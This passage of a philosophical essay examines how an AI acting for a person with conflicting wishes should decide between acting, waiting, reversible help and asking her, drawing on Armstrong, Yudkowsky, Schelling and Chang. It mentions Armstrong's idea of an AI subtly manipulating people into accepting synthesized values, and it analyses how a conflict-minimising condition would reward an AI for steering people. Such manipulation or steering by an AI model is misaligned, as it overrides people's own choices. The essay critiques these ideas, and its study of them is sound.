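Armstrong's robot also shows that filling a gap in preferences can create new ones. The robot dislikes each step a blegg takes along the conveyor belt toward the exit, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one anywhere else. To produce a single utility function, the method gives bleggs on the belt and bleggs elsewhere the same average score. If a blegg elsewhere scored 0 and each step lowered the score by 1, the squares of a four-square belt would score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The robot would then prefer a blegg at the start of the belt to one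 on the floor. Armstrong calls these values odd, and they disappear only because the robot has a meta-preference against them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should represent such gaps as they are. In one of their examples, someone must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find the two incomparable. An AI that filled this gap might reliably push her toward one country before she had formed a preference. They propose modeling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then acts on a ranking that may still have gaps. They still accept single scores for some choices, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

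Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability. He described a diner who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, but would then notice that she was going in a circle and stop. Which dessert she gets depends on which one she is offered first. He thinks similar pressures will push people toward consistent preferences anyway, so it would be better to choose a good utility function than to drift into an accidental one.

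Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer the problem of gaps in preferences by citing Elliott Thornley's point that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation if they never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. A woman who has turned down a legal career would refuse a slightly worse version of it later, even if she couldn't compare it with her present career in music. This rule protects her from losing out, but her career may still depend on which offer came first.

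Their argument is about gaps, so it doesn't extend to cycles, which are contradictions. An AI could therefore combine the two proposals by using the person's meta-preferences to resolve contradictions where possible, as Armstrong suggests, and leaving any gaps open. It would then not have the complete utility function Armstrong wanted it to have for that person.

### Revisions since 2019

Armstrong presented the agenda as an unfinished draft. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* later changed the definition of a partial preference because the old one couldn't express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". Work on the full toy model suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences. Related posts continued until at least April 2021, when one described a possible preference algorithm.

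Finding preferences in people's mental models, which Armstrong considered the most important part, depends heavily on neuroscience. By contrast, research on training AI from human feedback still generally assumed in 2026 that a person's comparisons reflect a single reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) plus some randomness. A system that relies on this assumption would treat the widow's two answers as noise around one true preference rather than as a contradiction to resolve.

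### When meta-preferences conflict

Meta-preferences can also conflict. Armstrong's example is someone who wants a simple moral system but also thinks human values are fragile and that simplifying them could destroy something important. His method combines conflicting meta-preferences by weight, then applies the result to lower-level preferences.

Suppose the widow's wish for relief has a weight of 10 and her wish to keep her grief a weight of 8. She wants her wish for relief to count for more, for her children's sake, but she also wants it to count for less, because she feels that it betrays her husband. If both meta-preferences have a weight of 3, they cancel out, and the wish for relief outweighs the wish to keep her grief by 10 to 8. If the second meta-preference instead has a weight of 6, the wish for relief falls to 7, which is less than 8. The method gives an answer in both cases,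 but in the first the answer depends entirely on her original weights and on Armstrong's default way of combining them.

Armstrong also has to prevent meta-preferences from changing their own weights. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while a wish that all simple meta-preferences count for less would reduce its own. He avoids most such loops by letting each meta-preference affect only those below it, but he lists self-referential preferences as an unsolved problem.

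Armstrong doesn't expect most contradictions to be severe, because people's desires are rarely exact opposites. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The partial treatment might be a similar compromise for the widow. But if the only treatment available removed her grief completely, the method would still favor one of her wishes over the other.

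Armstrong was more worried that people would reject any synthesis of their values just because it came from a machine. Such a person resembles the banana eater, since she would object to whichever values she received. He admitted he couldn't capture this attitude within the system, and suggested involving people in building the synthesis. In the agenda, he even considered having an AI subtly manipulate people into accepting the result, if its builders were confident that the result was safe. The widow's agreement gives the AI some warrant to act if she has worked through the trade-offs with it and accepts them, but none if the AI manipulated her into agreeing.

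## The argument for holding back, premise by premise

Armstrong's method gives an answer even when the widow's meta-preferences cancel out, but the answer then depends on his defaults. Someone who thinks an AI shouldn't act on such an answer could argue as follows:

1. An AI's warrant to act for a person comes from that person's idealized wishes.
2. Where those wishes are muddled, they don't favor acting over not acting.
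3. So the AI has no warrant to act on muddled matters.
4. Without a warrant, it should hold back.

Unlike the argument built from Frankfurt's account, this one doesn't depend on a theory about which desires are a person's own, so it covers the banana eater as well as the widow. It does depend on a demanding standard of warrant, under which a person's wishes must on balance favor acting. If any wish in favor were enough, the AI would have warrant both to treat the widow and to leave her alone.

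The argument also concerns only conflicts that survive idealization. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) imagined finding a man freezing to death in the woods. The man is too drowsy to feel the cold, and he refuses to jump up and down to get warm. Schelling thought it was easy to decide whether to obey the man's order to leave him alone. The man can't picture what will happen to him, but an alert version of him would want to get warm, so his volition isn't muddled.

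### Help without a settled wish

People often help others whose wishes they can't consult. A paramedic treats an unconscious stranger, and a parent gives a baby medicine that it tries to spit out. The paramedic can say the stranger would want treatment, but it is much harder to say what the baby would want.

Yudkowsky used infants to explain why CEV shouldn't begin by giving each individual their own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that amounts to a wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something else. He compared this to following philosophy "off a cliff". He also worried that people with Alzheimer's disease might not want to be rescued in the sense that most people would mean. His solution was to count the rest of humanity's extrapolated wishes too, so that help for the infant would come from other people's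 wishes rather than its own.

A simpler explanation is that the baby needs the medicine. Some philosophers think morality has several independent sources, so the duty to promote people's welfare is separate from the duty to respect their right to run their own lives. On this view, the baby's need is enough to justify treatment, because the baby has made no decision for the parent to override. An AI considering the widow would have to take both duties into account.

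A defender can protect the first premise by defining warrant as only the part of an AI's justification that comes from the person's wishes. Need would then be a different kind of justification. But the fourth premise then has the problem, because an AI without a warrant could still have a good reason to act.

Need doesn't settle the widow's case, because she is in no danger, and whether she would be better off without her grief is part of what she is torn about. But suppose she was so unhappy that she had stopped eating. If an AI waited for her to resolve her feelings about her husband, she might die first. Her need would be a strong reason to get her nourishment but a weaker reason to remove her grief, since she could recover her strength and still be grieving.

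### Which pizza, and whether to have pizza

Arbital's pizza case counts against the claim that muddled wishes don't favor acting. The eater's preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms form a cycle. Arbital points out that some people do have such preferences. Experimenters can produce them by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

Arbital lists four ways the AI could help him. It could go by what he would choose if offered all three toppings at once, by what he would enjoy most, or by what he would ask for if he knew his preferences were circular. Or it could let him choose the toppings and just keep the pizza free of poison. Arbital also lists four responses that seem less helpful. The AI could refuse to deal with him, or make error noises like a film robot that has just heard a paradox. It could bring him green peppers, its own favorite,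 although he prefers all three other toppings. Or it could bring him pepperoni, which would taste best to him, although he is a vegetarian.

Refusing is unhelpful because the eater is muddled only about which pizza to have. If we add "no pizza" to his options, he presumably ranks it below onions, pineapple and mushrooms. So his wishes favor feeding him over not feeding him, and the second premise is false in his case. But for the widow, "no treatment" is one of the two options she is torn between. Her wishes don't favor doing something over doing nothing, so the premise could still be true of her.

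The pepperoni example shows that an AI may use evidence about enjoyment only to choose among options the eater accepts. The eater would enjoy pepperoni most, but serving it to a vegetarian would still be wrong. The widow's loyalty to her husband may rule out the treatment in the same way. If it does, a prediction that she would feel happier afterward doesn't show that the treatment would help her.

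Even a person with a deep inner conflict is usually undivided about most things. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obviously necessary something was, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes would be to agree on it. He also suspected that humanity would want CEV to take only a limited set of emergency measures, not to decide people's futures. The same is probably true within one person. Both sides of the widow want an accurate account of the treatment, and neither wants the AI to throw away her husband's letters. They may also agree on parts of the dispute, for instance that any treatment must leave her memories intact.

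If an AI found no such agreement, it should suspect its own methods. Arbital says that if extrapolated wishes fail to cohere everywhere, the builder has probably picked a silly way to extrapolate them. This advice is about humanity as a whole, but it also applies to one person. If an AI concluded that the widow was muddled about food, medicine and her children's company, it would be more likely that its model of her was bad than that she was uniquely conflicted.

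Muddled wishes can also favor acting when one wish is much stronger. Someone who desperately wants an operation and has a faint, lasting wish to avoid it still wants the operation on balance. The second premise therefore needs to be narrower. A person's wishes fail to favor acting when they conflict over whether the AI should do a particular thing at all, and the person accepts no way of weighing them that favors doing it.

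Conflicting wishes need not be equally strong. By the small-improvement test, two options are tied only if a small improvement to one would settle the choice. A free taxi to the clinic wouldn't settle it for the widow, so her options aren't tied, and the AI can't just choose between them at random.

### Opposition to doing nothing

Suppose, then, that the widow's wishes don't favor treating her over leaving her alone. They may not favor leaving her alone either. If they favor neither, an AI that needed her wishes to support whatever it did could neither treat her nor leave her alone, yet it has to do one or the other. The fourth premise avoids this problem by requiring support only for action, but the earlier premises don't explain why only action should need it. A rule that every possible version of her must agree before the AI acts has the same gap, because it lets any version block treatment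 but lets none block leaving her untreated.

The banana eater shows the problem most clearly, since she will complain indignantly if she gets no banana. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to change its rules if people screamed at the results, or in advance if they predictably would. That works when some other rule would produce less screaming, but the banana eater will scream under any rule.

Schelling described a patient who begs at night to be allowed to die, is relieved at midday that nobody took this seriously, and begs again the next night. He thought the two selves could both be authentic, so it might be a mistake to look for the real one by asking whether the gloom of the night distorts the patient's judgment or the daytime self has forgotten how bad the nights are. He compared them to conjoined twins who must live or die together but don't share pain, one pleading for life and the other for death.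 Somebody still has to decide which plea to grant. A doctor who does nothing grants the daytime plea, and Schelling thought that legislators who forbid anyone to help the patient die have also taken a side.

They may well have taken the right side. But a doctor can't defend inaction here by pointing out that the patient's wishes conflict, since the nighttime self could use the same argument in its own favor.

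### Reasons to favor inaction anyway

A better defense for the doctor is that a refusal can be reconsidered tomorrow and a death can't. Much the same is true of the widow if the treatment is permanent. She could wait and have it next year, but once she had it, she couldn't get her grief back. Ordinary morality often reflects this difference. Schelling notes that people expect one another to stop a drunken friend from giving away all his money, quitting his job or joining the Foreign Legion.

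He also notes that the law's main protection against rash decisions is a compulsory delay. A delay protects against an impulse that passes before the delay ends. It does less for the widow, who has been torn for years, and the AI can't expect another month to change anything. The suffering during repeated delays is also permanent. If the doctor refuses the patient every night because the question will still be open tomorrow, the nighttime self never gets its way. Schelling worried that medicine had "recreated Hell" by keeping people alive regardless of their wishes, and he asked how many later selves would have to confirm an early decision before anyone respected it.

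Not every action is hard to undo. An AI can cancel a magazine subscription it took out for someone, but it can't apply for a scholarship after the closing date. Acting is often the harder choice to reverse, but an AI that assumed it always was would sometimes hold back when holding back was the permanent choice.

A second reason to hold back is that acting can destroy one side of the conflict. If the treatment removes the widow's grief, it may also remove the part of her that thought the grief was worth keeping. She might thank the AI afterward, but the part that would have objected would be gone. Schelling makes a similar point about people who are grateful for painful treatment that saved their lives. He wrote that if you hurt somebody else to save me, my thanks don't prove you did right, and he came to doubt that they prove it even when the person you hurt is me. If the AI leaves the widow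 untreated, both sides of her survive and she can go on arguing with herself. But inaction can sometimes remove a side too, as when a man torn about having children finds after ten years of hesitation that he no longer wants them.

A third reason for holding back is that a helper's own values may influence which of a person's conflicting wishes the helper sees as authentic. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reports that people usually credit a man's "true self", the part that makes him who he really is, when he becomes a loving father, but not when he becomes a neglectful one. When someone has conflicting desires, people tend to regard one as more authentic, and which one depends on their own values. For example, when a Christian is torn between attraction to his own sex and a belief that acting on it is a sin, liberals tend to attribute the attraction to his true self and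 conservatives do not.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans. Participants were told to imagine someone different from themselves in almost every way, then read about people who had changed. They again saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own politics. The effect was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 in the original study.

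These participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text, and none of them had to help anybody. A close friend or an AI with a detailed model of the person would know much more. But the findings suggest the mistake would be hard for a helper to notice. Strohminger and colleagues report that even misanthropes believe other people are good deep down. A helper who sides with the desire he approves of may therefore sincerely believe he is helping the person's true self. Yudkowsky's worry about people who interfere for a friend's own good could extend to an AI that learned to interpret conflicts from human judgments.

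A strict rule of inaction would give a biased helper less to decide, though it wouldn't remove the bias. Someone who thinks one of the Christian's desires is authentic and the other is mere conditioning won't see a muddle, so he won't apply the rule. Bias can also favor doing nothing. A helper who admires fidelity may decide that the widow's grieving side is the real one and describe leaving her alone as respect. The evidence is a reason to distrust a helper's opinion about which side is real, whether the helper then proposes to act or to hold back.

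### When waiting decides the matter

All three reasons are strongest when a person can wait without losing anything, and a deadline weakens them. The essay *Ambivalence in Clinical Decision-Making*, by a clinician who helps patients make medical decisions, begins with John, a seriously ill man who can either travel for hours to join an early trial of a new treatment or enter hospice care and live out his days at home. He says he will take it one day at a time, and his doctor agrees to check back in a month.

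Suppose an AI manages John's care and the trial stops accepting patients on Friday. John knows everything relevant about both options, and he still wants the chance of a longer life and to spend his remaining time at home. If the AI holds back until his conflict is over, he will miss the deadline and enter the hospice.

Here the point about permanence favors enrolling John, because he could leave the trial after a week but couldn't join it after Friday. Enrolling him would also keep both options open for longer, whereas missing the deadline would settle his conflict in favor of staying home. Bias could affect either decision. A helper who admires people who fight their illness would be tempted to enroll him, while one who believes in a peaceful death would be tempted to let the deadline pass and describe that as respecting his hesitation.

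Doctors still need John's consent before they give him an experimental drug, however the AI interprets his wishes. That is a good reason not to push him into the clinic, but a much weaker reason not to put his name on the list, since he could still refuse the drug when he got there. The argument for holding back therefore doesn't support letting the deadline pass.

In the essay's account, waiting can appeal to everyone involved because putting off a decision relieves anxiety, at least for a time, and doctors may go along with it to avoid a painful conversation. Some patients ignore a lump on the neck until they can no longer turn their heads. Most medical problems come back or get worse, so illness eventually forces a decision on people who have avoided making one. According to the essay, doctors who leave patients alone with a hard choice, believing that this respects their autonomy, may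 also make them less able to choose.

A deadline can help some of these patients. Moore, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Two Minds, One Patient*, distinguish several conditions that resemble ambivalence and argue that they may call for different responses. The essay, which draws on their work, says that someone whose thinking is still developing may need a deadline more than further information. A deadline could therefore help the actual John if he hasn't finished thinking, but it couldn't reveal a hidden preference in an idealized John who has finished and remains torn. The essay also says that people sometimes choose against their own values just to escape the discomfort of feeling torn. If, an hour before the deadline, John told the AI to enroll him, the AI would have an instruction to follow, but it shouldn't conclude that his conflict was over.

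Schelling's main example is harsher because the painful treatment can't be delayed. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if the wound is left open, but he still begs not to be burned. Three sailors hold him down anyway. Later in the film he shows no sign of resenting it.

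Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since he would have thanked the sailors. Then he noticed that he was saying so when he wasn't the one facing the iron. He concluded that he couldn't weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, even his own, any better than he could weigh one person's pain against another's survival. He found himself on the side of the Ahab who wants to live, but he described this as taking sides, not as the result of a calculation.

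Suppose Ahab's idealized wishes are divided between avoiding the pain and surviving. Under the fourth premise, the sailors should then let go of him, and he would die even though he might have settled the conflict within the hour. Their strongest reason for holding him down is that he needs the treatment to live. One can share Schelling's doubt about comparing pain with survival and still deny that a conflict between wishes is enough to make stepping back right.

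### Whether "no" should count for more than "yes"

A critic of the sailors could reply that Ahab said no. In the 2004 rules, which Yudkowsky partly withdrew, muddle weakens a "yes" faster than a "no". If that is right, muddled wishes would favor inaction by default, which would supply what the fourth premise lacks.

We can test the rule by asking about the same conflict in two ways, using the earlier strengths (10 for relief, 8 for keeping her grief) and discounts (half off a "yes", a quarter off a "no").

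| Question | Weight of "yes" | Weight of "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the AI treat her? | Relief: 10 × 0.5 = 5 | Grief: 8 × 0.75 = 6 | No treatment |
| Should the AI see to it that she keeps her grief? | Grief: 8 × 0.5 = 4 | Relief: 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | Treatment |

The widow wants the same things in both rows, and only the wording of the question differs. Equal discounts would favor treatment in both.

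A defender could answer that "yes" should always mean "yes" to an intervention by the AI, so only the first question is a proper one. But then the result depends on what other people have already done. Suppose that years ago a doctor implanted a pump in the widow that releases a drug to dull her grief, and that the AI can switch it off. Letting her grieve now requires an intervention. The rule gives that wish a weight of 4 against 7.5, so the pump stays on. If she had no pump, the same rule would leave her grieving. She may have reasons to prefer whatever she is used to, but the AI should count those reasons among her wishes.

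Muddle is a relation between two wishes, so it is a poor basis for discounting one more than the other. If the widow's wish to keep her grief casts doubt on her wish for relief, the reverse is also true. An AI responding only to muddle should therefore discount both wishes equally. Distance can justify unequal discounts, because one wish may be easy to explain to her and the other nearly impossible.

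Schelling's discussion of the law offers some better reasons to protect a "no". Under the American law he describes, a patient can't make an enforceable agreement for a weight-loss clinic to hold him after he asks to leave. Dr. Jekyll may ask to be locked up, but when Mr. Hyde asks to be let out, the clinic has to release him. Judges can apply this rule without deciding which of the two is authentic. Schelling wondered whether people should have a legal right to bind themselves, and the objection that impressed him most was that others would pressure them into using it. A judge in Los Angeles had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. If people can always take back their consent, employers, parole boards and spouses gain less by pressuring them to give it.

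The same consideration applies to an AI much more capable than the person it serves. The AI might misread her or pressure her without meaning to, and her refusal would be her main defense, so it has good reason to give great weight to "no". But this reason has little to do with muddle, since heeding a refusal protects people who are clear about what they want just as much.

It also has exceptions. Schelling imagines a patient who is allergic to anesthetics and signs a statement before witnesses, asking the surgeons to continue even if the patient begs them to stop. He expects the surgeons to follow the statement, since the patient foresaw the later "no" and decided beforehand that it shouldn't count. But Schelling doesn't think an earlier request always overrides a later one. Someone who had made a friend promise to help her die, whatever she said later, might plead when the time came that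 her earlier self couldn't have known what she knows now.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for trusting "no". Until the programmers set the AI running for good, he wrote, one can always refuse, and humanity "will be no worse off than before". That is a good argument for an off switch if people can live with their situation as it is. But he also believed that humanity needed emergency first aid, and refusing first aid leaves people worse off. If the widow refuses treatment today, she can choose again tomorrow, so a cautious AI loses little by believing her, whereas John can't choose again if his "no" lasts until Saturday. An AI has good reason to give "no" extra weight when refusing preserves a person's ability to choose, and less reason when it doesn't.

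### The version that survives

After these corrections, the argument no longer moves from muddle alone to holding back. It supports the weaker conclusion that an AI should not do something for a person on its own initiative when all of the following are true:

- Her idealized wishes conflict over whether the AI should do it at all, and not merely over how.
- No way of settling the conflict that she accepts comes out in favor of doing it.
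- No urgent need, or other reason apart from her wishes, is strong enough to justify it.
- Doing it would close off more of her options than leaving it undone for now.

The first two conditions are about muddle and show only that the AI can't justify acting by pointing to what she wants. The last condition provides the reason to hold back. If the first three were true but waiting would close off just as much as acting, the argument wouldn't favor either one.

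The widow meets all four conditions if the treatment is permanent and remains available. The man with the pizza fails the first, Ahab fails the third, and John fails the last. The banana eater probably fails the last too, since getting a banana and going without one are about equally easy to fix the next day. An AI would have to choose between those two outcomes on other grounds, perhaps by comparing how much she would mind each one while living with it, as Bykvist suggests.

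This version can also stop applying to someone whose wishes haven't changed. If the only clinic that offers the widow's treatment announced it would close in March, she would be just as torn as before. But leaving her untreated past that date would be as permanent as treating her, so the AI would need some other reason to hold back.

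## Between acting and refusing: waiting, reversible help and leaving the choice to the person

Until the clinic closes in March, the AI can give the widow time, arrange help that she can undo, or ask her to decide, rather than only treat her or leave her alone. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to suspend itself or call a programmer if it met too much muddle. An AI that serves one person can call that person instead.

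### When waiting is worth it

Waiting makes sense if the person may settle the matter soon and the delay does little harm. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, compares the two. Let p be the chance that she settles the matter during the delay, g the gain from then getting it right, and c the cost of the delay. Waiting pays when

p × g > c.

Suppose the hospital in Toronto will hold Marta's job open for another month. Getting the decision right is worth 10 to her, and the harm from a month of uncertainty is 3. If she has a 0.4 chance of making up her mind in that time, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which outweighs the harm. If her chance is only 0.1, the expected benefit is 1, and waiting isn't worthwhile. The assistant must then find another way to help her, because the rule covers only when to stop waiting.

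The chance that Marta will decide can also change while she waits. Suppose half the people in her position have an 80% chance of deciding in any given month, and the other half never decide. Her chance for the first month is 0.4. If the month passes without an answer, she is more likely to be someone who never decides. Her chance for the second month falls to about 0.13, so waiting again isn't worthwhile, even though waiting the first month was. An AI that updates its estimate this way won't put off a decision forever just because the person might decide tomorrow.

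In practice, the AI would have to guess these numbers. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, discusses the similar problem of when to stop looking for better options. People rarely know what further searching is worth, but they can learn by varying how long they search. Someone who often browses Netflix for half an hour and then picks the film it recommended can learn to stop sooner. The widow will decide about her grief only once, so she can't learn this way, but an AI could still estimate her chance from how long other people took to make similar decisions.

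### Help that the person can undo

Waiting has fewer drawbacks if the AI can do something useful in the meantime. When a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, *Constructive Alignment* recommends that an AI preserve her future options and not commit strongly to one estimate of what she wants. The paper borrows the concept of empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. Marta's assistant could ask Toronto for a later start date and ask her manager in Manchester about unpaid leave. Both requests are easy to withdraw, and they serve both of her wishes. For the widow, an AI could look for a version of the treatment that wears off after a month.

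This differs from doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* discusses a stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, which allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes that test, so an AI following the rule would probably often do nothing. But doing nothing can also close off options, as it would for John once his trial stopped accepting patients.

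A trial that a person can undo may also change what she wants. After making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research finding that this happens most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. After a month without grief, the widow might no longer want it back. The drug would have worn off, but the trial would have settled the question it was supposed to leave open. She could decide beforehand how long the trial should last and what would make her stop, which wouldn't prevent the change but would give her something to compare her later opinion with.

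Trying to serve both sides of a conflict can also serve neither well. In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx describe Aoife, an academic torn between a post in Italy and her family, friends and partner at home. She might take the post and travel back so often that both her work and her relationships suffer. An assistant that kept booking the flights would be following her wishes one at a time and leaving her worse off. Following the philosopher Justin Coates, Ventham and Coninx suggest that she can give one desire priority in practice while still valuing the other. They also accept that committing fully to one option can spare a person stress and the effort of further deliberation. An AI should therefore count that stress and effort among the drawbacks of delay.

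### Settling the matter by commitment

If an AI has extrapolated the widow's wishes correctly, it knows that no further fact will end her conflict. She may still be able to settle the matter. Ruth Chang thinks that when two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, people can settle the choice without discovering anything new.

In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang distinguishes the reasons a person finds from the reasons she creates. Someone choosing between philosophy and architecture may love philosophical questions, and a life spent on them might go well for her. She has those reasons whatever she decides. She can also commit herself to the satisfaction of working on hard problems. Chang describes this kind of commitment as "putting one's very self behind" a consideration, and holds that this act of will creates a new reason, which can make philosophy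 the better choice for her.

One objection is that a reason can't bind someone who can cancel it whenever she likes. Chang replies that other reasons are fragile too. Long-term depression could destroy the student's commitment, her love of philosophy and the good it does her. If a pill could change her desires instantly, we wouldn't conclude that desires had never given her reasons. Her reply is a fair defense of reasons that can disappear, but a commitment is still unusually easy to withdraw. So if Marta commits to Toronto on Monday, her assistant should check with her again before it gives up her apartment on Friday.

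Frankfurt came to think that nobody can become wholehearted just by deciding to, whereas Chang believes that commitment is directly under a person's control. Both could be right, because a commitment could create a reason without removing the opposing desire. The widow could commit to relief and still feel disloyal on the way to the clinic. She would be ambivalent by Frankfurt's standard, but she would have given the AI an answer.

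Commitment doesn't suit every kind of muddle. Nadia has to override at least one of her preferences whichever career she commits to. The banana eater could commit to the banana, but this would help only if she stayed committed after getting it.

People can also choose without committing. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an example from a talk Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025. A woman can drift into a relationship with Harry, and intentionally choose to be with him, without committing to a life with him. Harry then remains on a par with Tom and Dick, the other possible partners, whereas a commitment would have made him the best partner for her.

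An AI can't easily tell from people's behavior whether they find two options on a par, prefer one, or are indifferent. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will keep playing it, and an AI that learned from her behavior would mistake this for a preference. If she instead drifts into tennis this week, she may play soccer next week, and the AI would mistake this for indifference. Villiger suggests that designers could have an AI flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well. The AI could then use the flag to decide when to ask the person.

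### Which choices to hand back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many choices for people, but wants designers to build machines that recognize hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. She argues that a machine may flip a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but that the fact that two options are on a par never makes a coin flip permissible.

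This seems too strict for small matters. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) considers a choice between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick one arbitrarily, even if neither is better and the two are not equal. Chang's own examples include choosing between cereal and a doughnut. An assistant that demanded a commitment for such a choice would be exhausting, so the stakes should matter as well as the relation between the options.

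Chang's best argument is about the combined effect of many choices. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, the interviewer objects that an AI that ignored parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares such an AI to well-meaning parents who have firm ideas about their child's career, spouse and city. Each of their choices might be reasonable, but a child who followed them all would become the person her parents wanted and would have given up some of her own agency. An AI could do the same to Marta even if she could not call any one of its decisions a mistake.

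*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang that uses simplified models to test how software might hand hard choices back to people. Her team is prototyping an app in which users describe a choice they face. The app identifies whether it is a hard choice, takes users through the values involved, and asks what they might commit to. In recruitment, a similar system would flag a hard choice between candidates so that the hiring committee could decide which values mattered most.

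Wang argues that bringing in a human isn't enough in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, must choose a trajectory at every time step, weighing safety against comfort and progress, and no passenger could answer that many questions. But before setting off, a passenger could tell the car how cautious to be. More generally, an AI could ask a person to commit to a policy when asking about each decision would be impractical. This works only if the person can roughly foresee the policy's results.

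### Acting on a predicted commitment

An AI that knew Marta well might predict that she would commit to Toronto if she had another week. Accepting the job for her now would save time. According to Cheng, Chang allows that a machine may predict how someone would commit, but holds that its values will diverge from the person's unless the person actually commits.

When Fred asked for the wrong box, the diamond was in box B whether or not he knew it, so a helper who gave him that box acted on a reason that already existed. Marta's case is different if Chang is right, because part of the reason to go to Toronto won't exist until she commits to going. Similarly, a man who is sure that his neighbor will offer to lend him a ladder tomorrow doesn't have permission to take it today. An AI may be able to extrapolate what Marta would choose if she knew more, but that doesn't commit her to anything.

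This argument depends on a disputed theory of hard choices. Villiger notes that some philosophers think these choices are hard because we don't know some relevant fact. If so, a reliable forecast that Marta would choose Toronto might be evidence that Toronto is better for her, and the AI would have more reason to act on it. But the forecast would be hard to confirm afterward. If the AI accepted the job for her, Marta might commit to Toronto because she was already living there, and the AI would have helped cause the commitment it had predicted.

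A forecast can still justify preparations. The assistant could look up visa rules or find Marta an apartment with free cancellation. If she couldn't be reached before the offer expired, it could even accept on her behalf to keep the decision open for her, provided she could withdraw without penalty. But it should not resign from her job in Manchester based on the same forecast.

### Helping someone decide

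An AI can also help a person reach a commitment. Villiger describes two ways, using the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. A conversation with a chatbot may lead her to realize that she wants to take responsibility for other people's well-being, or she may find a reason in the chatbot's text that hadn't occurred to her and adopt it. Villiger thinks the reason can be her own in both cases, provided that she recognizes and endorses it. Asking which career is better and going along with the answer would not count as committing. The distinction is sound but hard to apply from outside, because someone who types "yes, that's it" could be endorsing a reason or just going along with the answer.

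*Constructive Alignment* goes further and makes inner coherence a condition that the AI's conduct has to meet. The paper divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. For instance, someone may work longer hours to support a family and find that the hours are harming the family. An AI could help such a person revise the goal so that it serves the commitment again. The condition is

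J = Σ γ^t × D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε, added up from t = 0 to T.

Here D measures how far the layers disagree at time t, given the person's preferences θ_t and her situation s_t, which includes her beliefs. The discount γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later conflict count for less. The tolerance ε is the most total conflict that the AI's conduct may lead to.

We can apply this to the widow over four months, with a discount of 0.9, a tolerance of 8 and invented levels of conflict.

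| What the AI does | Conflict in each month | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 13.8 |
| Talks it through at her pace | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 11.5 |
| Steers her quickly to one side | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 4.9 |

Only steering the widow meets the condition. Steering her toward relief or toward keeping her grief would give the same total, because the formula includes how long the conflict lasts and how severe it is, but not how it ends. An AI under this condition would therefore have an incentive to push each person toward whichever resolution was easiest to produce. That might be relief for the widow, because it feels good immediately, and staying in Manchester for Marta, because she wouldn't have to do anything.

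The formula counts conflict the AI didn't cause, which is part of the problem. *Constructive Alignment* describes the tolerance as a limit on the disagreement a system may "induce", but the widow was torn before the AI arrived. Builders could instead count only the conflict above what she would have had without the AI. Talking things through would then pass easily, since 11.5 is less than 13.8. Steering would still pass.

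The paper's other conditions would rule out some steering. One compares the person's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limits both the total change and the change at each step. A strict limit would rule out a sudden push, but a gentle push over a year could stay within it. The paper's limit on later dissatisfaction is a weak safeguard against steering, because someone an AI has successfully steered will probably be satisfied.

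Villiger, drawing on work by Sharadin, describes how this can happen with films. A recommender system can become more accurate by learning what a viewer likes, or by showing her the same kind of film until she comes to like it. To look for a similar effect in an AI that helps with decisions, builders could compare users who start out leaning in opposite directions. If nearly all of them end up on the same side, and the AI hasn't told them any important fact they didn't know, it is probably steering them.

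An AI also has a reason not to treat low conflict as a goal. Ventham and Coninx point out that desires direct attention. Because Aoife wants both lives, she is more likely to notice information about Italy and her hometown, and to vividly imagine life in each. An AI that made her wholehearted within a week might leave her knowing less about what she was giving up.

### When one option ends all the others

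People who are thinking about suicide often want both to die and to live. Like Feldman and Hazlett, Ventham and Coninx think this ambivalence can be reasonable. They conclude that it doesn't by itself show that a person's judgment is impaired, so intrusive intervention needs other grounds, such as the desire to die itself. They assume that at least some suicides are worth preventing.

The wish to live still matters to a helper because it is one of the person's own wishes. A helper who protects it acts at least partly on that person's behalf and doesn't have to claim that the person is irrational.

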